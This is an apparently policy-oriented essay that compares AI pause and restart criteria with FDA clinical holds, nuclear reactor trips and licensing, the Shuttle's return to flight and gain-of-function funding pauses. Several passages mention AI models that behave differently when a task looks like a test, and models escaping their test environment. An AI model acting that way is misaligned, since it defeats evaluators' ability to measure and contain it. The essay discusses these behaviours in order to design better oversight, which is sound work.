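A *clinical hold* is a closer parallel to an AI pause than stopping a trial for benefit, because trials that stop for benefit do not normally need to restart. *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), section 312.42 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a hold as an FDA order to delay a proposed study or suspend one in progress. During a hold on a running study, no new patients may join and receive the drug. Patients already taking it must stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

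The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold, including an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", unqualified investigators, misleading information about the drug and too little data to assess the risks. A later-stage trial can also be put on hold if its design clearly cannot answer the study's question.

The first of these grounds is about as vague as the ban on "unreasonable risk" that New York dropped from its AI law for lack of specificity. It works better in medicine because an outside agency applies it and must explain its decisions. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but within 30 days it must send a written explanation that names the affected studies and gives the reasons. These can be quite specific, such as an impurity in the product or a plan to give every volunteer a risky drug at the same time.

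To resume the trial, the sponsor must submit a written *complete response* that addresses every deficiency in that letter. By law, the FDA must then reply in writing within 30 calendar days. A late reply does not end the hold, because the sponsor may not restart until the FDA notifies it that the study can proceed. A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for the hold can ask for reconsideration through the agency's ombudsman and dispute procedure.

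The procedure doesn't say in advance how much evidence will satisfy the agency. But once the hold begins, the sponsor knows what it has to fix, and the agency judges its response. OpenAI's largest training run in August 2026 was waiting for "more evidence of alignment", and OpenAI decided when it had enough. An equivalent of the hold letter would have listed the failures and required OpenAI to respond to each.

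### Changing the plan before and after seeing data

A trial's written plan, or *protocol*, can change after the trial begins. The FDA is most concerned with which data the people making the change have seen. For example, a sponsor that has seen only the combined results for both groups can enlarge the trial without damaging its credibility if fewer patients than expected are having heart attacks.

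After someone has compared the groups' interim results, the safe changes are those the protocol already provided for, such as dropping a dose if it meets a stated condition. The FDA discourages unplanned changes that interim results may have influenced, and wants the sponsor to discuss them with the agency first. The monitoring committee should not redesign the trial, because it has seen those results. If news from another study calls for a change, the blinded sponsor or the trial's steering committee should propose it.

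There is an exception for emergencies. If the sponsor learns of an imminent danger to participants, it should make the changes needed to protect them as quickly as possible.

By this standard, Anthropic's July 2026 change to its threshold for AI research came too late. The new definition took effect a week before the cut-off date for the next Risk Report, and the people who approved it were free to look at the company's own measurements first. The new wording may well be better, but a trial sponsor that changed its main outcome in the same position would have trouble persuading anyone of the result.

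### What carries over to AI

The easiest part of a clinical trial's stopping rules for AI developers to copy is an analysis fixed in advance. Developers test many versions of a model, and a developer that needs a passing score to restart can keep testing until it gets one. If an unsafe model has a 5 percent chance of passing each test by luck, it has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. A resumption criterion should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark to account for repeated testing. It should also fix the prompts, tools and scoring before anyone sees a result.

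Blinding would work only in part, because a developer's staff use its models every day and inevitably learn what the models can do. Outside testers could still keep their tasks secret so that the developer cannot train a model to pass them. They could also score several models under code names without knowing which one is awaiting release. The FDA's rule on financial ties would exclude a testing company that sells the developer other services.

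A charter is easy to write, but it would not make an AI developer's safety panel powerful. Drug sponsors also appoint their own committees and have the final say, but they know that the FDA can read the committee's records and stop the trial. Most AI developers' internal safety panels have no such regulator behind them.

The statistics are much harder to transfer. A z-score boundary such as 2.41 works because statisticians know how z-scores vary when a treatment has no effect. Nobody knows the corresponding distribution for a dangerous AI model. The tasks in a safety test are not a random sample of the situations the model will meet, and the model may behave differently when a task looks like a test. A developer would therefore have no sound basis for claiming that its trigger has a 5 percent error rate.

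Medical researchers can also check their stopping rules against past trials. Bassler and colleagues used hundreds of comparable trials to measure how far early stopping distorts results. But there have been only a handful of AI pauses, each with a different trigger and model.

The harm in a drug trial also has a limit. BHAT's board could wait until 318 patients had died because the trial had enrolled a fixed number of people, many of whom were likely to die in either group. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, and a model that escapes or is obtained by malicious people can injure people who never agreed to take part. An AI developer cannot wait until enough catastrophes have occurred to establish a statistically significant difference in their rate.

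## Automatic shutdown and restart of nuclear reactors

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically within seconds if its pressure exceeds a limit that people chose years earlier, so nobody has to decide at the time whether to stop it. When a clinical trial crosses its stopping boundary, by contrast, a committee meets to discuss what to do.

Engineers call the automatic shutdown of a reactor a *trip* or a *scram*. A reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons and stop the reaction when fully inserted into the core. In many reactors, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. A trip cuts the current, and the rods fall in within a few seconds. A power failure has the same effect, so the shutdown doesn't depend on electricity.

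The *reactor protection system* consists of the sensors and circuits that trigger a scram, or rapid shutdown. It monitors quantities such as power, pressure and coolant flow. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two planned reactors in Texas, lists conditions, any one of which triggers a scram. A good reading on one quantity therefore cannot offset a bad reading on another, whereas most AI frameworks leave room for an overall judgment.

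### Why the sensors vote

A sensor can give a false alarm, which shuts down a healthy plant, or miss a real danger. Making it more sensitive reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. The Texas design addresses this trade-off by shutting down the reactor when at least two of four channels signal danger.

Suppose that each sensor has a 1 percent chance of giving a false alarm and a 1 percent chance of missing a real danger. These figures are invented, and much worse than a plant would accept. A false trip now requires two or more false alarms at once, which has a probability of

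6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006.

The 6 is the number of pairs among four sensors, and the 4 is the number of ways to choose three. The system misses a real danger only if three or more sensors miss it:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004.

The same arithmetic gives the results for other voting rules.

| Trip when | False trip | Missed trip |
|---|---|---|
| A single sensor signals | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
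| Any one of four signals | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |
| Two of four signal | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Two of three signal | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| All four signal | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |

Two-out-of-four voting is far less likely than a single sensor to miss a needed shutdown or to trigger a false one. It also lets technicians take one sensor out for repair and still have two-out-of-three voting.

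The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If 5 percent of missed signals came from a shared fault that disabled all four sensors, that fault alone would cause a missed trip with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. That is more than a hundred times the calculated figure. A fifth identical sensor would hardly help, but one that works differently or measures something else might. Similarly, four outside testers who all ran the same AI benchmark could all miss a danger that the benchmark doesn't detect.

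### From a safety limit to a setpoint

The *setpoint* is the reading at which the system orders a trip. Engineers derive it by working backwards from the *safety limit*, a value the plant must never exceed. Below that is the *analytical limit*, the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes the trip begins. The setpoint is lower still to allow for instrument error. According to guidance from ISA (2000), a professional society for automation engineers, a correct setpoint starts the trip before the analytical limit is reached, which keeps the plant below the safety limit.

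Pressure in a pressurised water reactor is a good example. A manual from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, gives the normal value as 2235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or about 150 times the pressure of the air. *Safety Limits*, an unofficial study guide by nostem, gives the safety limit at the Salem plant in New Jersey as 2735 psig. The figures for the steps between these two values are invented, but they lead to a realistic setpoint.

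If the pressure could rise by 60 psi per second in the worst accident considered, and the signal and rods took 5 seconds to stop the rise, the pressure would overshoot the trip setpoint by 300 psi. This calculation leaves out the safety valves, which open at 2485 psig and would help limit the pressure.

Analytical limit = 2735 − (60 × 5) = 2435 psig

Suppose the sensor's calibration could be wrong by 15 psi and its reading could drift by another 20 psi between checks. Engineers commonly combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because they are unlikely to all be at their worst in the same direction at once.

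Highest acceptable setpoint = 2435 − √(15² + 20²) = 2410 psig

A cautious engineer might subtract another 25 psi and set the trip at 2385 psig. The safety margin is then 350 psi, and the setpoint is still 150 psi above normal pressure, so ordinary fluctuations shouldn't shut down the plant. Each part of the margin has a stated reason, so if a new sensor drifts less, engineers can recalculate only the drift term. Anthropic published no such breakdown for its old sixfold buffer.

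The industry learned to allow for drift partly from its experience in the 1970s, when plants reported large numbers of setpoints that had drifted outside their permitted limits. ISA developed its standard in response. Engineers still disagree about how much certainty a setpoint needs. NEI, the industry's trade association, objected to a 2014 draft of the regulator's guidance because it seemed to require that the chance of exceeding the analytical limit be no more than 2.5 percent. That dispute is about how large the allowance for error should be, and both sides know which limit they are protecting.

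### Who may restart a reactor

In the United States, these limits are part of each plant's licence. Section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*) calls the automatic setpoints *limiting safety system settings*. For any quantity with a safety limit, the operator must choose a setting that triggers automatic action early enough to correct the problem before the plant reaches that limit.

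The rule makes restarting much harder after a plant exceeds a safety limit than after an ordinary trip.

| What happened | What the operator must do | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor tripped and stayed within its safety limits | Find out why it tripped and whether the equipment worked | The operator, after its own review |
| Required safety equipment fell below its minimum performance | Shut down, or take a remedy that the licence permits | The operator, once the equipment meets the requirement |
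| The reactor exceeded a safety limit | Shut down, notify the regulator, and record the cause and the corrective action | The regulator |

If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, "operation must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission". At the Salem plant, if a running reactor exceeded the pressure limit, operators would have an hour to stop the chain reaction and bring the reactor to hot standby.

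After an ordinary trip, the protection system has worked as the safety analysis predicted, and the operator mainly has to find and fix the fault that caused the trip. If the plant has exceeded a safety limit, either the equipment failed or the analysis was wrong. The operator was responsible for both, so its own assurance is no longer enough to justify a restart.

AI frameworks seldom use the kind of trigger in the middle row, which fires when a safeguard stops working, even if nothing dangerous has happened yet. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its monitoring without needing agreement on how dangerous the model is.

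### Two years at Davis-Besse

An inspection, rather than an automatic trip, revealed the most serious problem at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio run by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. The plant shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. FirstEnergy then inspected the nozzles that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel, because the NRC had asked operators about them after cracks were found at another plant. On 6 March, employees found a cavity in the steel lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through small cracks for a long time and corroded the metal, as NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004) recounts.

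The protection system had no sensor for the thickness of the lid, and the pressure would have fallen only after corrosion had broken through it. The system would presumably have tripped the reactor at that point, but one of the main barriers against a release of radioactivity would already have been gone.

On 13 March the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter that kept the plant shut and set out six commitments. The company had to preserve the damaged parts, determine the root cause, check the rest of the cooling system, and get approval for any repair. It also had to assess how serious the damage had been and meet with the NRC to get permission to restart.

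In April, the NRC set up an oversight panel, which issued a Restart Checklist in August. The final version has 31 items under seven headings. Many have little to do with the lid, including those on radiation protection, the accuracy of records sent to the regulator and the performance of managers. One concerns emergency pumps that debris could have damaged during an accident.

The panel updated the checklist three times during the shutdown. The NRC kept finding faults that had affected other safety systems, and it would have been unreasonable to ignore them just because they weren't on the first list. Still, FirstEnergy could fairly have complained that the requirements kept changing. Nuclear Engineering International reported in early 2003 that the company hoped to restart in April, but it had to wait almost another year.

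The NRC never definitively established how the corrosion had progressed. It accepted FirstEnergy's account as plausible and considered that sufficient, because the company had replaced the whole lid with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan. An AI developer has no equivalent replacement for a model that misbehaves for unknown reasons. The NRC also wanted to know why the organisation had missed the damage, and FirstEnergy produced seven assessments of its management and staff.

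In December 2003, inspectors tested whether the plant was ready to restart and found problems. A second team watched operations around the clock and had to confirm that FirstEnergy had fixed them. On 26 February 2004, the panel's chairman recommended a restart (Grobe, 2004, *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*). James Caldwell, head of the NRC's regional office, signed the approval on 8 March, just over two years after the plant had shut.

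Caldwell wrote that the NRC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate safely. That standard is about as vague as anything in an AI framework, but the attachments go through the checklist item by item and either give the reason for closing each item or name the inspection report that gives it. Outsiders who disagreed could at least see which finding they disputed.

As conditions of the approval, the NRC also required FirstEnergy to pay for annual independent assessments for five years and to inspect key parts of the cooling system again partway through the next fuel cycle. The NRC kept the oversight panel in place and assigned an additional inspector to the site.

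Even so, failed valves forced the plant to shut again about a day after restarting. Hauter (2004), in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*, a statement for the campaign group Public Citizen, called it troubling that nobody had found the faults earlier. That is a reasonable criticism of a two-year review. The second shutdown is also a good argument for restarting slowly with inspectors present, since the repairs took less than two weeks and startup resumed on 26 March.

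Critics also objected to the NRC's refusal to hold a formal public hearing on the restart, although the panel held frequent public meetings. NIRS (2004), an anti-nuclear group, said that it had tried to raise fire safety violations with the panel. It also said that in August of that year, months after the plant had restarted, the commissioners upheld the refusal to hold a hearing.

### Changing a setpoint or the plant

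An operator that wants to raise a trip setpoint in its licence must ask the NRC for a *licence amendment*. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026) summarises one batch of applications, on which the public had 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing. If the NRC finds that a change involves no significant hazard, it can approve it before the 60 days end, and even before the comment period ends if a delay could force a plant to shut down or reduce its output. The prospect of a shutdown can therefore speed up a change here too, but the NRC still decides whether to approve it.

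Plants also make many changes that don't touch these limits, and the NRC could not review every new pump or procedure. Under eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may make a change alone if it passes a screening test. The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, the document that explains why the plant is safe. It needs an amendment if the change would do any of the following:

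- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report covers, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the methods of calculation used in the safety analysis.

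The regulation splits the first two of these into six, which makes eight criteria in all. The operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

The last criterion prevents an operator from switching to a more lenient calculation and then using up the margin gained. It exempts adjustments to a method that give cautious or essentially unchanged results, and methods the NRC has already approved for that use. Anthropic's July 2026 change to how it measures research progress would probably have needed outside approval under such a rule, because the change made the threshold harder to meet.

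The screening test is under revision. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed two changes to section 50.59. Operators could use the calculated risk of core damage, or of a large early release of radioactivity, to show that an increase is minimal. They could also adopt new calculation methods without separate approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking models.

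The NRC argues that modern simulations are more accurate than the methods in many old safety reports, and that requiring an amendment discourages plants from using them. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping fixed tests in 2024. The argument is stronger for reactors, because simulations can be checked against decades of operating data and an outside agency would still approve the checking process. But the wider proposal also reflects a view that current safety margins are too large. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that it removes "unnecessary conservatism".

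The agency took public comments until 31 August and expected to issue the final rule in December, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). Objectors have at least had the full text of the proposed rule and the reasons for it since July, which is notice that Anthropic's policy does not guarantee.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

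Salem's pressure limit depends on how much stress steel pipes and vessels can withstand, which engineers can calculate and test. Nobody has identified a measurable property of AI models and a value beyond which catastrophe becomes likely, so a developer has no safety limit from which to subtract its allowances. Anthropic's threshold of doubling the rate of AI progress is a setpoint without a known limit above it. Better measurement could show whether the rate had increased by a factor of 1.97 or 2.1, but it couldn't establish whether a factor of two is the right threshold.

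A model such as OpenAI's Astra may also behave differently if it detects signs of a test, whereas measuring pressure with a gauge doesn't change it. Voting among several tests would not fix that, because the model might detect such signs in all of them.

A tripped reactor still produces some heat from radioactive decay, so operators must keep cooling it, but this heat fades with time. Stopping an AI model, by contrast, does not make it any less capable or less worth stealing.

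The comparison works better for containment than for capability. Whether a model has left its sealed test environment is a question of fact, and network sensors can detect a connection in seconds. OpenAI has already adopted an automatic stop for training when a model reaches the internet. A developer could also copy the two levels of restart authority. If the system stopped the model inside the barriers, the developer would review the event and could restart without outside permission. If the model reached a computer outside them, the developer would need permission from an outside body to restart. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the developer would have needed that permission.

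## How two long pauses ended: the Space Shuttle and gain-of-function research

The NRC could keep Davis-Besse shut until the repairs satisfied it. After the Space Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, no safety regulator had that power over NASA, although an independent group checked NASA's work against a published list of conditions. The US government's pause on funding certain virus experiments, from 2014 to 2017, had no such list and was to end when the government adopted a new policy.

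### Fifteen conditions for flying again

Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external propellant tank and made a hole in the heat-resistant front edge of the left wing. On the way down, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's structure.

Foam had been falling off the shuttle's external tank for years before the Columbia accident. Investigators found foam loss on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, according to the Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which later checked NASA's repairs. The foam that doomed Columbia came from a part of the tank that had also shed foam in October 2002, two flights earlier. NASA began working on a redesign after that flight but kept flying, and no rule required it to stop in response to foam loss,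 a lagging indicator.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made 29 recommendations and marked 15 of them for completion before the next flight. FlightGlobal quoted the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, as saying that those 15 required NASA to reduce the debris coming off the tank, toughen the orbiter (the winged craft that carries the crew) against whatever still hit it, and find a way to inspect and repair damage in orbit.

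Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, thought its longer-term recommendations were harder but more important. The board expected NASA's attention to safety to fade with the memory of the accident, and wanted lasting changes to the agency's organisation and culture. But it required only a detailed plan for the main reorganisation before the next flight. Resumption criteria tend to favour changes that someone can finish and inspect by a certain date, which isn't possible with culture.

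### What counted as "met"

Spaceflight Now later reported that NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, had promised to carry out the recommendations exactly as written. In June 2003, he appointed the task group, led by the veteran astronauts Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, to judge whether NASA had done so.

The task group assessed whether NASA had met the *intent* of each recommendation, and it wrote down its own interpretation of each one. This mattered most for the foam insulation on the tank. The board had told NASA to "initiate an aggressive program to eliminate all" debris shedding from the foam, which literally required NASA only to start a programme. The task group's interpretation required NASA to eliminate every source of critical debris that might hit the orbiter. This was stricter because it demanded a result, though it also allowed the tank to shed harmless debris.

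The group could also close an item conditionally. In April 2004, it did this for inspections of the carbon panels that protect the wings and listed four things it still needed, including impact test data and an updated inspection manual. The last of them arrived in February 2005, and the group fully closed the item two weeks later.

By 8 June 2005, the task group had accepted 12 of the 15. On one item, NASA did more than the board had asked. The devices that catch pieces of the booster rockets' separation bolts had a safety factor of 0.956, the board had found, when the specification required 1.4. A factor below 1 means a part could fail under the load it is supposed to carry. NASA redesigned the devices, although testing them properly would have been enough to meet the board's request.

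On 27 June, the group ruled that NASA had not met the remaining three.

| Condition | What NASA had done | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the tank shedding debris | Removed the foam ramp that had broken Columbia's wing, added heaters to prevent ice, and improved the way workers sprayed foam by hand | The tank could still shed pieces large enough to cripple the orbiter |
| Toughen the orbiter | Measured how hard an impact it could survive, and chose four of 17 possible improvements to install before flying | A long-term approach to strengthening the carbon panels |
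| Inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit | Added cameras and sensors, and developed several repair methods | Virtually every repair method had limitations |

The score of twelve out of fifteen is misleading, because the three failures correspond to the three lines of defence that Gehman had described, and all concern the hazard that destroyed Columbia. The successes included digital photographs of finished work and a rule that two people must be present when workers seal part of the vehicle. These were sensible conditions, but nobody should have given them the same weight as those about the foam.

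The foam work fell short because NASA set a limit on debris from the tank before it knew how much the orbiter could tolerate. The tank's engineers met the limit, but later work showed that the orbiter could tolerate less than the limit assumed.

### The launch of July 2005

The Return to Flight Task Group could not stop a launch. It wrote in its *Executive Summary* (2005) that it "can not, and will not" determine whether the next flight was safe. That decision belonged to NASA's head, by then Michael Griffin. Spaceflight Now reported that engineers could not say precisely how dangerous the remaining ice was, but that senior managers agreed the risk was acceptable. For the first two flights, NASA also planned for the crew of a damaged Shuttle to shelter on the International Space Station until another Shuttle could collect them.

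Discovery launched on 26 July 2005, 29 days after the group's verdict. A large piece of foam came off the tank during the ascent but missed the orbiter. To meet the conditions for flying again, NASA had added cameras since the accident, and these filmed the foam and helped reveal the danger quickly. NASA grounded the fleet again and did not launch another Shuttle until 4 July 2006.

The foam came from a protuberance air load ramp, a long wedge that shielded cables and pipes on the side of the tank from the airflow. NASA had kept these ramps because it knew of no foam loss from them since a design change after the seventh Shuttle flight. Its evidence was incomplete, because on about 30 percent of all missions nobody had pictures that could show whether the tank had lost foam. The task group had noted that the ramps could become large debris if they came loose. NASA removed them before the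 2006 flight.

The group was therefore right that the tank remained dangerous, and its verdict did not delay the launch by a day.

### Dissent and schedule pressure

Some members thought the group's findings were too strict, and others thought they were too lenient. According to a minority opinion, NASA had met the foam condition because it had started an aggressive programme to eliminate debris, within limits it had documented. This was close to the literal reading the group had rejected.

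Seven other members thought the overall picture was too favourable. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, wrote that judging the recommendations one at a time could give an incomplete picture of what NASA had accomplished. They criticised NASA's leadership and management. No item on the list directly measured how well NASA was run, so an agency could pass nearly all of them and still have the weaknesses that worried the seven.

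One condition on the list covered schedule pressure, because the accident board had found that the timetable for building the space station put pressure on the Shuttle programme. The board accepted that deadlines can be useful but doubted that anyone could define or measure the point where they become harmful. The task group judged this condition met based on NASA's new planning tools and processes.

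The rest of the group's findings make that verdict look generous. NASA shipped a second tank three days before the board reviewing the tank's design met, because the review had slipped past the date when the tank needed to ship. The second tank might have been needed for a rescue, and an earlier meeting had found nothing to prevent shipping. The Shuttle's retirement date had a larger effect. After the president decided to retire the fleet by 2010, NASA abandoned its long-term plan to toughen the orbiter, which was one of the conditions for flying. But NASA did postpone the launch from May to July 2005 to install a heater, after its own analysis found that ice on a fuel-system pipe was an unacceptable risk.

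### The funding pause of 2014

*Gain-of-function research* gives a virus or microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic, but an altered strain might escape.

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, gave recent safety incidents at federal laboratories as the reason in its notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The incidents led the government to reconsider the risks of experiments that had not caused them, much as OpenAI paused training more widely after its July 2026 incident.

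According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer attributes" making influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases MERS and SARS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The trade newsletter Instrument Business Outlook reported that the pause did not cover research on naturally occurring viruses. The government could withhold only its own money, so it asked researchers with existing grants or private funding to pause voluntarily.

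Researchers soon disputed the words "reasonably anticipated". Viruses mutate constantly, and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that it was hard to say how much deliberate mutation would make an experiment subject to the pause. The government left funding officers and researchers to discuss this for each grant.

It was also unclear whether the pause depended on scientists' intentions. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* described it as covering projects whose *intent* was to make a virus more dangerous. But a scientist might adapt the MERS virus to infect mice to test a vaccine, without intending to make the virus more dangerous to mammals, even though they could reasonably expect that result. This work would be allowed under a test of intent but might be stopped if the test were what the scientist could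 expect.

The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The NIH initially stopped 21 projects but let 10 of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, resume before the pause ended.

### A policy instead of a list

The official condition for ending the gain-of-function pause was a "robust and broad deliberative process" that led to a new policy. Popular Science's *U.S. To Stop Funding Superviruses, For Now* reported at the time that the government expected this to happen in 2015. The new policy did not come until December 2017, more than three years after the pause began.

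The NIH commissioned a risk-benefit study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which delivered more than a thousand pages. Records of laboratory accidents were too poor for a reliable estimate of the absolute chance of a pandemic, so Gryphon mostly compared the risks of altered viruses with those of natural ones. In 2016, a federal advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

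The NIH then lifted the pause and added a layer of review for the riskiest grants, according to The Verge Today's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). HHS's new framework applied to any pathogen likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, if someone had enhanced its ability to do so. It thus covered more pathogens than the pause but set a higher bar for how dangerous the result had to be. A committee of federal experts considered eight criteria before advising the funding agency:

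- Independent experts consider the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen it would create is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No equally effective and less risky method could answer the same question.
- The researchers and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to an accident.
- They are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
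- The type of funding allows continuing oversight.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

None of these has a pass mark, and two reasonable committees could disagree about most of them. Still, a researcher has to answer questions that a single danger threshold would not cover. The fourth would also be useful in AI development, since a developer might be able to learn the same thing from a smaller model.

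The framework also kept the disputed phrase "reasonably anticipated." The committee saw a project only if a funding agency referred it as reasonably anticipated to involve such a pathogen. It reviewed only a few projects in its first years.

### The pause that began in 2025

In May 2024, the White House replaced this system with rules that required special review for more experiments, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Universities prepared to follow the new rules, but the rules never took effect. They were due to start on 6 May 2025, and President Trump ordered a replacement the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

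The president's order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In June, in a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH told researchers that it would suspend such domestic projects "at least until implementation of the new policy". The White House had 120 days to produce that policy. Reason (2025) reported that it missed the September 2025 deadline. The policy came more than ten months after that deadline.

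This pause covered more than three kinds of virus, and a new argument began over its scope. Many of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The campaign organisation Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 affected tuberculosis awards, twelve of which the NIH had flagged under a single clause of the order. In a letter to the White House, an NIH official listed another 172 awards, on various subjects, for possible suspension. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were actually suspended in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

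The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Research that only *could* lead to such an outcome may receive funding after a new independent body reviews it and makes a recommendation.

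The new policy defines its terms more carefully than the government did in 2014. Research has "the potential" for a given outcome if relevant experts "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count. Even so, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

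The policy also contains a pause trigger for research already under way. If a project may meet the definition of banned research at any time, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency and the institution's reviewers within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected result of this kind can lose federal funding for up to five years. The penalty gives scientists a reason to look for such results, but it may also discourage useful experiments that come close to meeting the definition.

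The suspension continues. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says it will end once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The deadline for the review body was 18 October 2026. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, until 17 November, but another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. By early December, there was no public sign of the guidance or the review body.

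Meeting those conditions will not by itself restart any particular experiment. Reviewers could still find that a suspended project belongs in the banned category, and the project would then lose its federal funding when the pause ended.

### Conditions compared with case-by-case review

Because the Shuttle had a list of conditions, anyone could read a month before launch which three NASA had not met and why the group had reached that conclusion. Griffin had to take responsibility for flying anyway. When the virus funding pause ended in 2017, outsiders learned that the government had a new procedure, but not whether any particular experiment had become safer. A government could meet that kind of resumption criterion without improving any laboratory.

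Case-by-case review also has advantages. The paused virus projects differed far more than the three remaining Shuttles did, so one list of required changes would have suited few of them. Case-by-case review can also continue after work restarts. The Shuttle task group, by contrast, stood down when it delivered its final report on 17 August 2005, as *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work* reported. The fleet was grounded again by then, and the group played no part in checking the repairs for 2006.

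Neither approach gave the outside experts a veto. NASA flew after an unfavourable verdict, and the new US review body for pathogen research will only make recommendations, although agencies cannot fund the relevant projects without its review. Requiring a review is weaker than requiring approval, but it prevents an agency from restarting work before anyone outside the project has examined it. OpenAI had no comparable obligation before it restarted its largest training run in August 2026.

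The Shuttle's list also had no fallback for a condition that proved impossible to meet. The task group concluded that the tank would always shed some debris, so NASA could either keep the fleet grounded indefinitely or fly with the condition unmet. The accident board could have specified a fallback in advance, such as allowing flights with an imperfect tank only while a second Shuttle stood ready to rescue the crew. NASA made such a plan for the first two flights, but the plan was voluntary, so NASA could drop it afterwards.

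## Proposals for developers to slow down or pause together

When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, its rivals could keep training their models. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause even if others did not, partly because less careful developers would then set the pace of AI development. Some proposals would address this by having several developers pause on the same trigger.

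Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if both paused. A developer can avoid the danger of stopping alone by making its pause conditional on others pausing. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Anthropic said it expected to pause if others verifiably did.

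But if every developer promises to pause only after another does, nobody has to go first, and they can all keep racing without breaking a promise. A shared trigger avoids this because it commits everyone to stop when the same event occurs. It still requires a way to detect cheating quickly, since a developer that secretly continues gains a lead until it is caught.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a shared trigger with five steps:

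1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who stop the same activities on their own similar models.
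4. The first developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards. Other developers strengthen their own safeguards where appropriate.
5. Work restarts only when the models reach certain safety thresholds.

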